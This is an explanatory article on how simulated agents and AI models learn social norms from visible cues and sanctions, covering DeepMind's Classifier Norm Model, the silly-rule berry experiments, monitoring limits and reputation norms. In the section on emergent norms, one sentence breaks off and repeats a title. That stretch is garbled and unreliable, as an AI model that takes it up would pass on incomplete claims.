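# Learning Social Norms by Watching: What Visible Cues Reveal and What They Miss

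## What is a social norm, and what can a learner observe of one?

A social norm is a group's shared classification of behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable, which members uphold through their reactions to one another. Examples include rules about queueing, tipping and table manners. Norms vary between groups and are often unwritten, so a newcomer has to learn many of them by watching. Robots and software agents that operate among people have the same problem. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a new employee at a care home with a care robot there. Both need to learn where they can walk without disturbing residents, when somebody may change the television channel, and how people line up for snacks. Normative competence is researchers' term for the ability to work out which norms a group enforces and to act on them.

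### Classification and sanction

Several research groups that build or test norm-learning agents take their definition of a social norm from work on law. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, describe social norms as a community's evaluations of which behaviour deserves approval and which deserves disapproval. People expect any representative member of the community to share these evaluations, so one person's private distaste for loud ties is not a norm.

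A small model of a market shows why people need a shared classification of conduct. Two buyers deal with one seller, who can profit at a buyer's expense. A buyer can punish the seller only by refusing to trade for one period. A boycott by both buyers deters the seller, but a boycott by one costs the seller too little to do so. The buyers hold different private views of what counts as a breach, and they cannot talk to each other. Each will bear the cost of a boycott only if both rely on a common classification of the seller's conduct. In a legal order, an identifiable body such as a court issues that classification. An informal norm has no such body, so a newcomer must infer the classification from what people do and how they react.

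Another widely used definition starts from expectations. Sontuoso (2024), in *Mathematical frameworks for the analysis of norms*, attributes it to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. On this definition, a norm is a regularity in a group's behaviour that exists because people prefer to conform, given what they believe others will do and what they believe others think one ought to do. The two accounts agree about most everyday cases. The classification account is more practical for a learner that relies on observation, because such a learner can sometimes see people's reactions but cannot see their beliefs.

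Neither account requires a norm to be useful. Li and colleagues mention what the literature calls "silly rules", such as what to wear on one's head or how far to stand from a stranger, which people enforce as seriously as rules that prevent harm. Norms also cover far more than the conduct people complain about. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, point out that groups classify almost every behaviour, and that the freedom to choose one's books is as much a norm as a ban on blasphemous ones. A learner therefore needs evidence from the group, because it cannot work out the group's norms from which acts cause harm.

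Much of that evidence comes from sanctions. A sanction is a reaction that shows another agent disapproval, and it can be as mild as a frown or as severe as a refusal to trade. It is public if all agents can observe it. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built the Classifier Norm Model (CNM), an agent that learns from public sanctions to predict which behaviour its group will punish. They explain the idea with car horns. A motorist has an opportunity to sanction whenever another driver is within earshot. A honk counts as disapproval and silence as approval. If every car had a camera and a microphone that fed a common database, these sanctions would be public, and a driver new to a city could learn local customs from them.

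The example also shows that a sanction can be unclear, since drivers honk to warn of danger as well as to scold. Even obvious disapproval may not reveal which rule was broken. Wynn and colleagues note that people commonly sanction by silence, avoidance or exclusion, which carry little information about the rule. Someone whose coworkers stop inviting them to lunch knows that something is wrong but may have no idea what.

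NormGym, a simulated community for testing AI models, deliberately removes this difficulty. Li and colleagues let every agent make forbidden moves, so a newcomer cannot infer what the community permits from what is physically possible. A red X appears over an agent for one step whenever it makes a forbidden move, and only then. Li and colleagues acknowledge that feedback in real settings may be noisy.

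### Prohibitions and obligations

An agent breaks a prohibition by doing what it forbids and an obligation by failing to do what it requires, often by a deadline. Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, treat both as applying in a particular context. In their example, travellers between any two cities must not pass through London. Someone who flies from Aberdeen to Paris via London breaks this norm, but someone who visits London for its own sake may not be breaking it.

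*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) defines norms more exactly, for agents in a simulated orchard beside a river. Its prohibitions specify a set of actions and an outcome, and an agent violates one when any of those actions produces that outcome. For example, an agent may not move onto a square that has apples and lies in someone else's territory. Its obligations specify a trigger, a required outcome and a time limit. For example, when an agent in the role of cleaner finds the river more than 30% polluted, it must clean the river within the next 20 steps, and it violates the obligation if those steps pass and it hasn't.

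Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan add that the distinction is not fundamental, because negating the outcome turns a prohibition into an obligation, and vice versa. The distinction still matters to an observer who sees only part of what happens. In *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015), a monitor can conclude at once that an agent broke a prohibition if it sees the forbidden action, or met an obligation if it sees the required one. It must know the actions of all the agents to conclude that an agent kept a prohibition or neglected an obligation, and otherwise its verdict is "unknown".

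### Designed and emergent norms

Norms in artificial societies have two main origins. *Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget, 2020) distinguishes prescriptive norms, which set out what agents must or must not do, from emergent ones. Designers usually decide on the prescriptive norms before the system starts running. Oren and Meneguzzi observe that designers of many such systems also assume that these norms never change and that every agent receives the complete list on arrival.

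An emergent norm arises from the agents' own interaction and learning, without a designer's rule. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, a 2025 work, *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025)

In a hybrid approach, designers supply some initial norms and let the agents develop them further. Researchers often declare that a norm has emerged once a set percentage of agents follow it, according to *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS* (2020). That test measures only conformity, so a habit, a regular behaviour that nobody is sanctioned for dropping, can also pass it.

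The origin of a norm affects what it means to learn it correctly. We can check a learner's answer against a designer's rule, but an emergent norm has no standard outside the group. In the simulations of Vinitsky and colleagues, an act counts as a transgression only because the group has sanctioned similar acts before. A designed norm can still be unknown to the learner. In NormGym, the experimenters fix the rule and the newcomer has to discover it.

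### Three sources of evidence

A newcomer can learn from sanctions on its own acts, from the behaviour of others and the sanctions they receive, and from being told.

Sanctions on the learner's own acts are the most direct evidence of a norm, because the learner knows what it has just done. But it has to break the norm to get this evidence. In NormGym, the newcomer loses a fixed amount of reward for each violation. Outside a simulation, a violation may also affect other people, as when a care robot gets in their way by blocking a corridor before it learns not to.

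By watching others, a newcomer can learn norms without being sanctioned. A sanction on someone else suggests that the community rejects what they did, while unpunished behaviour helps rule out mistaken guesses. In a well-behaved group, though, violations may be too rare to learn from. Oren and Meneguzzi therefore compare the plans that agents carry out with other plans that would have reached the same goal. If every traveller to Paris avoids London although a route through London exists, there may be a norm against going through London. This inference depends on knowing the other reasons for avoiding a place, such as a road full of potholes, and Oren and Meneguzzi assume that all agents share this knowledge.

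The easiest way to learn a norm is to have it explained, when someone is willing to do so. Wynn and colleagues exclude explicit statements from their experiments because these would reduce norm learning to following instructions. Communication can also be less explicit. *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (2024) distinguishes sanctions from "tells", which are direct messages of approval or disapproval, and "hints", which convey an attitude only implicitly.

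### Classifiers, reinforcement learning and vision-language models

A classifier is a function that assigns data to one of a fixed set of categories. Hadfield and Weingast give the example of a spam filter, which labels each e-mail as spam or not spam. Programmers commonly train classifiers on labeled examples. A record of acts, each marked as sanctioned by the group or not, can supply these examples.

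Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. An agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually adjusts its policy to collect more reward over time. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each situation. When several agents learn in the same world, one agent's sanction can lower another's reward, immediately or later.

A vision-language model is a large AI model that takes images or video together with text and answers in text. It can learn many common norms from its training data before it encounters a particular group. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 50 arbitrary norms for NormGym, such as zigzag queues and fixed walking directions, so that a model would have to learn them from the community instead of recalling them.

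### State, observation and history

Researchers often describe a community of learning agents as a Markov game. At each step, every agent chooses an action, and the current state of the world and the agents' actions together determine the probabilities of the next state. Each agent then receives its own reward. In a partially observed game, each agent observes only part of the state.

Suppose agents A and B share an orchard beside a river, and their group has a norm that nobody may eat an apple before helping to clean the river. At step 1, B cleans the river while A faces the other way. At step 2, B walks to the orchard. At step 3, B eats an apple in front of A.

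| At step 3 | What it contains | Does it settle whether B cleaned first? |
|---|---|---|
| State | Both agents' positions, the remaining apples, the river's pollution level | No: another agent could have cleaned the river |
| A's observation | B eating an apple, and the nearest trees | No |
| History | Every state and action since step 1 | Yes |

The history is the full sequence of situations and actions up to the present, whether or not the learner saw it. A perfect memory would not help A, because A never observed the cleaning. A designer could enlarge the state to include a record of past actions, but A would still need to observe that record.

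Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan define a norm as a function that takes an agent's history and returns 0 for compliance or 1 for a violation. Their agents can observe every state and action. The newcomer in NormGym also sees the full state and everyone's actions and sanctions, and lacks only the norm. Vinitsky and colleagues give each agent a partial observation, which is closer to what a robot with a camera would see.

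Some norms can be checked with very little of the history. In NormGym, a ban on entering a marked zone depends only on the square an agent enters. Other norms there depend on the time, the agent's earlier actions, or its social group. A norm sorts behaviour into acceptable and unacceptable, but a learner has only images or records of behaviour. These may leave out what the norm depends on, which may limit the norms it can learn.

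## How did artificial agents learn norms from a visible cue?

A visual cue is a feature of an image, such as a colour or a position, that correlates with whether somebody broke a norm. Agents that learn from images depend on such cues because many offences are over before anyone looks. Raphael Köster and Joel Leibo of the AI company DeepMind worked on two projects that gave simulated agents visual cues. In the earlier project, the experimenters fixed the norms, and offenders changed colour. In the later one, which produced the Classifier Norm Model (CNM), the agents had to use one another's sanctions to learn what their group disapproved of.

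### Marked offenders and silly rules

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, studied agents that gather berries in a small two-dimensional world. A fuller account appeared in *PNAS* in January 2022 as *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. Eight agents share the world, and each learns by reinforcement from the coloured pixels around it. The berries come in 24 colours and are plentiful, so the agents hardly compete for them. Each berry is worth four points. The pink ones are poisonous, and 100 steps after eating one, an agent starts getting only one point per berry. By then it has eaten many other berries and is unlikely to work out which one harmed it. This is a credit assignment problem, the problem of deciding which earlier action caused a later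 gain or loss.

A taboo can bring the bad consequence closer to the act. When an agent eats a taboo berry, every other agent sees it change colour, but it can't see the change itself. Every agent can also fire a beam at a neighbour, and the payoff depends on whether that neighbour has changed colour.

| Target of the beam | Points for the agent that fires | Points for the target | Total for the group |
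|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |
| Marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |

A successful hit removes the mark. Punishment always reduces the group's total reward, but an agent that hits a marked neighbour gains a net reward, which gives it an incentive to learn to punish. Köster and colleagues compare this to medieval Iceland, where an official called the law speaker could publicly label an act unlawful but private citizens had to punish it.

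Each population of 12 agents learned from scratch under one of three conditions. In the first, no berry was taboo. In the "important rule" condition, only the poisonous berry was taboo. In the "silly rule" condition, the poisonous berry and one harmless berry were both taboo, and eating either produced the same mark. Fifteen populations trained under each of the two conditions with taboos.

Without rules, the agents showed no sign of learning to avoid the poison. Under both sets of rules, they soon spent less time poisoned, and after the initial learning their groups earned more total reward, even counting the reward lost through punishment. More surprisingly, the useless second taboo helped. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and compared the groups' total rewards in each. Groups with the silly rule earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods than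 groups with the important rule alone. The advantage in the fourth and fifth remained significant after correction for the ten comparisons, but the advantage did not last to the end of training.

The likely reason is the order in which the agents acquired their skills. They first learned not to fire at unmarked neighbours, a mistake that lost them 20 points each time. Next they became better at finding and hitting marked ones. They began eating fewer taboo berries only after that, because an agent has no reason to obey a taboo that nobody enforces. A second taboo creates more offenders early in training, so agents get more practice at punishing. This practice helps with both taboos, since a marked agent looks the same whichever berry it ate. Compliance transfers less easily, because an agent has to learn separately for each berry that eating it leads to punishment.

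Practice matters in this model because punishing takes skill. An agent has to notice the mark, move within range, turn and fire, and it gathers no berries in the meantime. Many game-theoretic models instead treat punishment as a single choice.

Köster and colleagues also compared populations. Those that punished more in the first fifth of training spent less time poisoned in the second fifth. The correlation was strong under the important rule (r = −0.79) but weaker under the silly rule (r = −0.39), where it could have been due to chance (p = 0.15). The researchers also took agents out of training and placed each one in an empty room with a single object. Agents that had trained with the silly rule fired sooner at a marked agent and were slower to approach the poisonous berry. Since no group was there to influence them, these tests show that the agents themselves had learned different things.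 Extra practice plausibly produced the difference, but this is an inference.

In the 2020 version, Köster and colleagues also varied the number of agents, the number of berry types and the delay before the poison took effect. The silly rule tended to help more in bigger groups and when the poison was harder to identify, but the benefit didn't rise steadily. They tried groups of six to ten agents, and the benefit was largest with eight.

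The mark makes enforcement much easier than it would be among people. An agent can punish an offence it did not witness, because the offender's colour still shows it. The agent doesn't need to know which berries are taboo, since the environment classifies every meal without error and shows the result. Köster and colleagues call it a clear limitation that their environment supplied both the norms and the reward for enforcing them, which meant the experiments could not show how norms emerge.

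### How the Classifier Norm Model learns

Vinitsky and colleagues removed the ready-made verdict, so each agent had to learn its own classification from the sanctions that it and others handed out.

The process starts with sanctioning opportunities, which occur whenever one agent has another within range of its beam and the beam, which needs a pause after each use, is ready to fire. As with the car horns, a shot at the next step counts as disapproval and anything else counts as approval. This can overcount approval, because an agent busy eating may ignore a neighbour without having any view of its conduct.

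All agents then receive the same public record of every opportunity to punish that arose in the group, the decision made at each, and what the potential punisher could see at the time. The agents do not share their rewards or policies, a choice Vinitsky and colleagues made for practical reasons. Companies with competing self-driving cars may not want to reveal what they reward their cars for, and human drivers have no way to publish their rewards, but self-driving cars and human drivers can both signal disapproval by honking.

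The view in the record is a single image, called a frame. It measures 88 by 88 pixels and covers nine squares in front of the agent, one behind it and five on each side. The input window is the part of the history that a learner can use to judge an act. For the CNM's classifier, this window is one frame, taken just before the decision whether to fire.

Each agent trains its own classifier on this record. The classifier is a convolutional network, a type of neural network that detects small local patterns in an image and combines them into larger ones. For each frame *i*, it outputs a number *pᵢ* between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that punishment follows. At each update, the training procedure samples *P* = 32 opportunities that ended in punishment and *P′* = 1,024 that did not. It then adjusts the network to reduce a cross-entropy loss:

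*L* = −λ [ (1/*P*) Σ log *pᵢ* + (1/*P′*) Σ log(1 − *pᵢ*) ]

The first sum covers the punished cases and the second the unpunished ones. The constant λ, set at 0.01, controls how strongly the loss changes the network. The loss is high when the classifier gives a low probability to a punishment that happened or a high probability to one that didn't.

The formula averages the two groups of cases separately, so 32 punishments count for as much as 1,024 non-punishments, and the classifier cannot get a good score by always predicting no punishment. The averaging also makes the classifier sensitive to weak tendencies. Suppose that agents punish grey neighbours at 4% of opportunities and coloured neighbours at 1%, that they meet both equally often, and that the frames differ in nothing else. Grey agents then make up 80% of the punished cases but only about 49% of the unpunished ones. The output that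 minimises the loss for a grey neighbour is 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.49), or about 0.62. If any output above 0.5 counts as a prediction of punishment, the classifier predicts punishment for grey agents even though the group punishes them at only 4% of opportunities.

The prediction affects behaviour through a pseudoreward, an extra reward that the designers build into the agent but do not count in the game's score. An agent that hits a neighbour receives +α if its classifier predicted punishment and −β if it did not. The pseudoreward is zero when the agent hits no one, so agents are not penalised for leaving offenders unpunished. In the main experiments the penalty is twice the reward, with α = 0.2 and β = 0.4 in one game and α = 1 and β = 2 in the other.

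In the example with grey neighbours, every agent would now earn a bonus for hitting them. More agents would do so, giving the classifiers a much clearer pattern to learn from the public record. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect, in which the group strengthens an initially weak pattern of sanctions by copying it. This can happen whether or not the initial pattern is sensible.

The agents learn to comply by trial and error. A first hit freezes an agent for 25 steps and leaves a temporary mark. If the agent is hit again within 50 steps, it loses 10 points and is out of the game for another 25 steps. Agents therefore have good reason to avoid whatever gets them hit.

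An agent's policy has more information than its classifier. It receives the current frame and the classifier's prediction, and its recurrent network carries information forward from earlier steps. In principle, an agent could remember that a neighbour took food a while ago and fire at it for that reason. But the classifier alone determines which punishments earn the bonus, and if nothing in the latest frame reveals the earlier act, it will treat the neighbour like any other agent that looks the same. The agent may then receive the penalty β for punishing from memory.

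### Colours that record past work

Vinitsky and colleagues tested the CNM in two games. In both, the group has to agree on one of several ways to cooperate (a start-up problem), and each agent would prefer to leave the work to others (a free-rider problem).

In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents share a field with 384 berry patches. The berries are red, green or blue, and agents can replant a patch in another colour. Half of the agents get two points for a red berry and one for any other, while the other half get two for green and one for any other. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so a group does best if it plants only one. But the two halves score more from different colours, and planting takes time that agents could spend eating.

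In Clean Up with Startup Problem, the agents eat apples, and the supply depends on two types of pollution. Apples grow best when the group cleans up one type and leaves the other. If the agents clean both equally, they are no better off than if they had cleaned nothing. They have to settle on one type, but each would rather eat while others clean.

In both games, an agent's colour depends on the work it last did. An agent that plants a red berry or cleans red pollution turns red, and one that keeps eating without working turns grey. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to a child with chocolate on its face after eating a cookie. Anyone who sees the child can tell what it did, even if they didn't watch it eat. In the same way, the colours in the current frame show some of what the agents did earlier.

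These colours reveal less than the mark that Köster and colleagues used, which showed that an agent had broken a rule. Red shows only that an agent has planted or cleaned something red, and the group's sanctions determine whether that is acceptable.

The colours are an imperfect record, and the designers had to adjust them. In Allelopathic Harvest, an agent that eats a berry turns grey with probability 1 − *m*, where *m* is the share of the most common berry colour. If that colour covers 90% of the field, the chance is 10% per berry. The designers added this rule because a nearly uniform field leaves little to replant, so agents that had done their share would soon look like free riders. Without the rule, agents had learned to keep recolouring berries to avoid this, at the expense of the harvest.

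In Clean Up, an agent turns grey only when it eats its 21st apple in a row without cleaning, so a coloured agent may have eaten 20 apples since it last cleaned. In Allelopathic Harvest, every agent starts out grey, so a grey agent early in an episode may not have had time to plant anything. A classifier that links grey with punishment cannot tell such an agent from a free rider by its colour.

### What the groups achieved

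Vinitsky and colleagues measured how well the classifiers predicted punishment by their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of violations recognised and the share of lawful acts recognised. An act counted as a violation if punishment followed it, and guessing would score 50%. In preliminary runs, balanced accuracy rose above 90%, and the researchers used that point to decide when to stop training the classifiers. They chose 100 million steps for Allelopathic Harvest and 50 million for Clean Up. Accuracy stayed fairly high afterwards even though the agents kept learning, which suggests that the groups' norms did not drift much.

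The classifiers learned to predict punishment even when their output had no effect on the agents. Their accuracy settled faster with the pseudorewards switched on, because the agents changed their behaviour to match the predictions. High accuracy therefore does not mean the same thing here as it would with a fixed rule, since the classifiers helped create the norm they were describing.

The norms were probably simple. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the early ones amounted to firing at agents of a certain colour, or at any agent that might compete for a berry in view. The second is possible because an agent can also fire the beam selfishly, to remove a rival from the food. Such a shot is still recorded publicly as disapproval, and the classifier learns from it like any other.

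Even so, the groups benefited. Vinitsky and colleagues compared agents that had the CNM with agents that used the same learning algorithm without the classifier. They ran Allelopathic Harvest with 20 random seeds and Clean Up with 10, where a seed sets the random starting point of a run. In Allelopathic Harvest, the CNM raised the dominant berry's average share of the field above 50% and increased the group's collective return, the sum of all agents' rewards. In Clean Up, agents with the CNM concentrated on one type of pollution, and collective return rose considerably. These totals exclude the pseudorewards, so the increases do not simply reflect bonuses for punishing. The number of hits stayed the same or increased, so the gains did not come from punishing less.

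Some runs differed from the averages. One run of Allelopathic Harvest fell back into complete free-riding late in training. Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent prefers, though this can still be much better than not settling on a colour. A field of one colour produces three times as many berries as a field divided equally among three colours. If agents eat whatever grows, the average berry is worth 1⅓ points in a mixed field, 1½ in a red or green field and 1 in a blue field. Before counting the time spent planting, a blue field therefore yields 2¼ times as many points as a mixed one, but only two thirds as many as a red or green one.

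A bad norm of this kind can persist because agents that depart from it are punished. Vinitsky and colleagues calculated how often agents of each colour were hit. In Allelopathic Harvest, free riders were clearly more likely to be hit early in training than agents that planted the dominant colour. In Clean Up this difference was noisier. The difference was even sharper between agents of the dominant colour and those of the second most common one, so an agent that switched to a rival crop could expect more punishment. This pattern of punishment is evidence that the groups had norms and not just habits.

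Vinitsky and colleagues do not fully explain why the CNM groups usually ended up with beneficial norms. They say that in other games the same design might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms.

### What happens when parts of the design change

Vinitsky and colleagues also ran three ablations, experiments that remove or alter one part of a system to find out what it contributes. They ran all three in Clean Up because it has fewer agents and runs faster, and they used ten seeds for each.

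In one ablation, the classifier kept learning throughout training. Collective return rose sharply early on and then quickly declined. Vinitsky and colleagues could not establish why, but one of the two explanations they offer is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned from old data as it trains on new data. Once the agents stop free-riding, the record contains few free riders, and the classifier may forget that the group punishes them. The agents then lose their bonus for punishing free riders, and free-riding can return.

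The other explanation is that stray shots mislead the classifier. Agents that learn by trial and error sometimes fire at random, and once most of the group is cooperating, most of the targets are cooperators. The classifier may then come to associate cooperation with punishment and encourage more punishment of cooperators. On either account, the norm's success degrades the evidence the classifier needs. Freezing the classifier, by setting its learning rate to zero, avoids the problem. But a frozen classifier cannot learn a new norm if the group's norms later change, so this would not suit a robot that has to live with people for years.

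Another ablation made sanctions private, so each classifier trained only on the sanctioning events that its own agent experienced. These groups did better than groups without a classifier but worse than groups with the full public record. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the classifiers had too few examples and learned a noisier version of the norm. When an agent was punished, its classifier received the punisher's view of the event, as if the agent could imagine exactly what the punisher had seen. The task would probably have been harder for a learner that had only its own view.

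The last ablation set both α and β to 0.9, which reduced the penalty for firing against the classifier's prediction from its usual two points to 0.9. An apple is worth one point, so an agent could now come out ahead by firing against the prediction if the shot won it an apple. Collective return fell slightly but stayed above that of the groups without a classifier. The CNM's benefits in this game therefore do not depend on the penalty always exceeding what an agent could gain by going against its classifier.

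### Where the limit lies

Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier can learn a norm only if an "identifiable visual cue" correlates with the behaviour. They attribute this restriction to its convolutional network. An earlier version of the paper specified that the network acts on a single timestep. That detail matters because designers can also feed several frames into a convolutional network at once. The restriction has separate causes in the network, the environment and the input window, and each needs a different remedy.

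The CNM's classifier is a small network, with two convolutional layers followed by three ordinary ones, so it might miss a subtle arrangement of agents and objects in its input image that a larger network would detect. The reported accuracy does not show whether the network was large enough, because agents earned a bonus only for punishments that their classifiers predicted, and the groups were therefore likely to develop norms that the network could represent. A norm too complex for it would have had little chance to take hold, so the classifier's failure to learn that norm would not have shown up in the results.

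In both games, the colour change let a single frame show an agent's last work. Without it, a frame might show an agent standing among red berries with no sign of who had planted them. None of the three ablations removed the colours, so it is unclear how much of the CNM's success depended on them. The colours suited the games' norms, which were about which work to do and whether to do any. They would be of little use for a norm about taking turns, because they do not show who worked before whom. In NormGym, a newcomer does not need such colours because Li and colleagues let it observe the other agents' behaviour directly.

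Because the classifier sees only one frame, it must give the same output for any two histories that end in the same frame, even if the group punishes one and accepts the other. No improvement to the network can remove this limit. The designers chose the one-frame window, although their definition of a sanctioning opportunity also allows for earlier steps. They suggest that an extended CNM could learn from clips (short runs of consecutive frames) that precede each sanction, and that different norms might then emerge. This would work only if the act that explains the sanction happened during the clip and in view of the agent whose frames it contains.

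## Which rules can be recognised from a single view?

A learner can recognise a violation from a single image only if the image contains enough information to tell whether somebody broke the norm. If a church forbids hats, a photograph of a man wearing one inside is enough. A photograph of a car pulling away from a junction does not show whether it was that car's turn, and better image recognition would not help because that information is not in the photograph.

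### When two histories look alike

Let *v*(*h*) be the verdict on a history *h*, which is 0 if the agent kept the norm and 1 if it broke it, as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan define it. Let *o*(*h*) be what a learner sees of that history. The norm is identifiable from these observations if, for all possible histories *h* and *h′*:

*o*(*h*) = *o*(*h′*) implies *v*(*h*) = *v*(*h′*)

This condition fails if even one pair of histories looks the same but only one of the two breaks the norm. Every classifier receives only *o*(*h*), so it must give both histories the same answer and will be wrong about one of them, however large it is and however much data it has learned from.

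*Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) gives a version of this condition for software that watches for violations. The monitor gets answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions about each state of the world. Two states look alike if all the answers match, and two histories look alike if their states match step by step. The monitor reports a violation if every history that looks like the current one breaks the norm. It reports compliance if they all comply with it, and returns "undefined" if some do and some don't. A monitor is perfect for a norm if it never returns "undefined".

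One example is a stretch of ring road with a limit of 60 mph, where cars travel at 60, 70 or 80. The camera detects only whether a car is going faster than 70. This is enough to establish that a car at 80 has broken the limit, but cars at 60 and 70 look the same, so the monitor cannot determine whether either has broken it.

Alechina and colleagues show that adding a question never creates new undecidable histories and may remove some. They also stress that a monitor is perfect or imperfect only relative to the histories that can occur. The same camera would be perfect on a road where nobody ever drove at 70. Background knowledge can also help by ruling histories out. If an apple has disappeared and only one agent was near it, an observer who missed the act can still work out who ate it. In the experiments in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, a monitor that reconstructed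 unseen actions performed 74% better on average than a traditional one.

The ring-road monitor tracks the whole sequence of states, even if it observes each one poorly, whereas the CNM's classifier receives only a single frame.

### How large the error must be

A norm that is not identifiable may still be easy to recognise most of the time, if the ambiguous cases are rare or nearly always turn out the same way. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of an observation *x*, and *p*(*x*) the probability that somebody broke the norm, given *x*. The best a classifier can do is to give the likelier verdict for each *x*, and it is then wrong with probability min(*p*(*x*), 1 − *p*(*x*)). Averaging over all observations gives the least possible error, which statisticians call the Bayes error:

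least possible error = Σₓ *P*(*x*) min(*p*(*x*), 1 − *p*(*x*))

The sum is zero only if every observation that occurs always goes with the same verdict.

An all-way stop is a junction where every driver must stop and the first car to arrive goes first. Suppose that in 25 of 100 crossings with two cars waiting, the car that arrived second sets off first, out of turn. A frame taken at that moment shows two cars at their lines, one starting to roll. If nothing else in the frame shows who came first, all 100 frames are the same observation, with *p*(*x*) = 0.25, and the least possible error is 25%.

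A classifier that labels every case "lawful" reaches this minimum. It is right 75% of the time but never detects a violation, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

Now suppose the junction has a lamp that shows which car arrived first and is right 90% of the time, whether or not the driver goes in turn. On average, a classifier that follows the lamp flags 22.5 of the 25 violations and 7.5 of the 75 lawful crossings.

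| Classifier | Violations recognised (of 25) | Lawful crossings recognised (of 75) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "lawful" | 0 | 75 | 75% | 50% |
| Always answers "out of turn" | 25 | 0 | 25% | 50% |
| Follows the lamp | 22.5 | 67.5 | 90% | 90% |

The lamp gives an imperfect record of arrival order in the current frame, just as an agent's colour in the CNM's games gives an imperfect record of its past work.

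A classifier with 90% balanced accuracy may still falsely flag many drivers. In this example, a quarter of the flagged drivers had gone in turn. If only 5 crossings in 100 were out of turn, the lamp would flag 4.5 of them and 9.5 lawful crossings, so about two thirds of the flagged drivers would be innocent. Balanced accuracy and plain accuracy would both be 90%, but a classifier that never flagged anyone would have a plain accuracy of 95%.

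A classifier therefore maximises plain accuracy by flagging an observation when *p*(*x*) is above one half, and balanced accuracy by flagging it when *p*(*x*) is above the overall rate of violations. Weighting punished and unpunished cases equally in the CNM's training has the same effect as using the lower threshold.

### What each kind of rule requires

Norms differ in how much of the history they depend on, and some depend on things that no camera records.

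| Kind of rule | Example | What the learner must know | Is one frame enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance or place | No hats in church | How somebody looks, or where they are | Usually |
| Relations among people in view | Do not stand between a speaker and the audience | Where everyone involved is, and which way they face | Usually, if all of them are in the frame |
| Order and duration | The first car to arrive goes first | When each event happened | Only with a trace, such as a numbered ticket |
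| Omission | Clean the river within 20 steps of finding it polluted | When the duty began, and everything the agent did before the deadline | Only with a record, such as a signed rota |
| Role and ownership | Only staff may enter the kitchen | Who holds which role, or who owns what | Only if uniforms or signs show it |
| Reputation | Refuse help to people who have refused others | How the other person behaved earlier | Only if the reputation is on display |
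| Intent | Do not trip anyone on purpose | What the person meant to do | Rarely, though posture may give a hint |
| Others' expectations | Bring a gift if your hosts think guests should | What members of the group believe | No, though their reactions may give a hint |

Rules about appearance, place and the arrangement of people are the only ones in the table that a frame can often settle without a marker or record. Even for these rules, a frame shows a situation, not an act. Li and colleagues define permissible behaviour in NormGym by the state before a move, the actions of all the agents, and the state after it. A picture of somebody inside a forbidden zone shows only the state after. This is enough to show a breach of a rule against being in the zone, but not of a rule against entering it, because the person may already have been there when the zone was marked out.

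Designers can make a rule easier to recognise from a single view by adding markers. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulated orchard, each of the three roles has its own appearance, and visible marks show which territory belongs to which agent. The territorial marks have no other function. Without them, an agent picking its own apples would look just like one taking a neighbour's.

One norm may also fall under several headings. The duty to clean the river applies only to cleaners, so an observer needs to know an agent's role as well as what it has failed to do. The observer can tell from a uniform that an agent is a cleaner, but not whether it has neglected its duty.

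### Reputation norms

Research on indirect reciprocity describes unusually exactly how much information a norm can require. Indirect reciprocity means helping one person and later receiving help from someone else because of the good reputation this earned. In the standard model, a donor can either pay a cost *c* to give a recipient a larger benefit *b*, or refuse. Observers then label the donor good or bad. *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules* (2023) divides a social norm into an assessment rule, which assigns these labels, and an action rule, which specifies whom to help. An observer needs the assessment rule to judge an act.

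Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2018), in *Social norm complexity and past reputations in the evolution of cooperation*, rank assessment rules by the facts that they use. Each order adds one fact to those below it:

| Order of norm | Fact added | Situations to judge | Possible norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Whether the donor helped | 2 | 4 |
| Second | The recipient's current reputation | 4 | 16 |
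| Third | The donor's own current reputation | 8 | 256 |
| Fourth | The recipient's previous reputation | 16 | 65,536 |

Each fact has two possible values, so it doubles the number of situations. A norm labels the donor good or bad in each situation, so there are 2^n possible norms for n situations.

Suppose a frame shows Ana refusing to help Ben. Under image scoring, a first-order norm, helping is good and refusing is bad, so an observer can judge Ana from that frame alone. Under stern judging, a second-order norm, a donor should help good recipients and refuse bad ones, so the observer also needs to know Ben's reputation. That depends on how he last treated somebody else and on that person's reputation at the time, which depends on a still earlier encounter. The evidence needed to judge Ana could therefore stretch back indefinitely. If Ben wore a badge showing his current reputation, one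 frame would be enough.

Groups have a reason to use norms that depend on more than the act itself. As *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* explains, image scoring cannot keep cooperation stable when people sometimes fail to give help they meant to give. Under image scoring, a donor who refuses to help a free rider gets a bad reputation, which discourages the refusals that would deter free riding. In *The leading eight*, Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2006) examined the 4,096 combinations of 16 strategies and 256 third-order norms. They found eight norms that can maintain cooperation, and that achieve nearly full cooperation when errors are rare.

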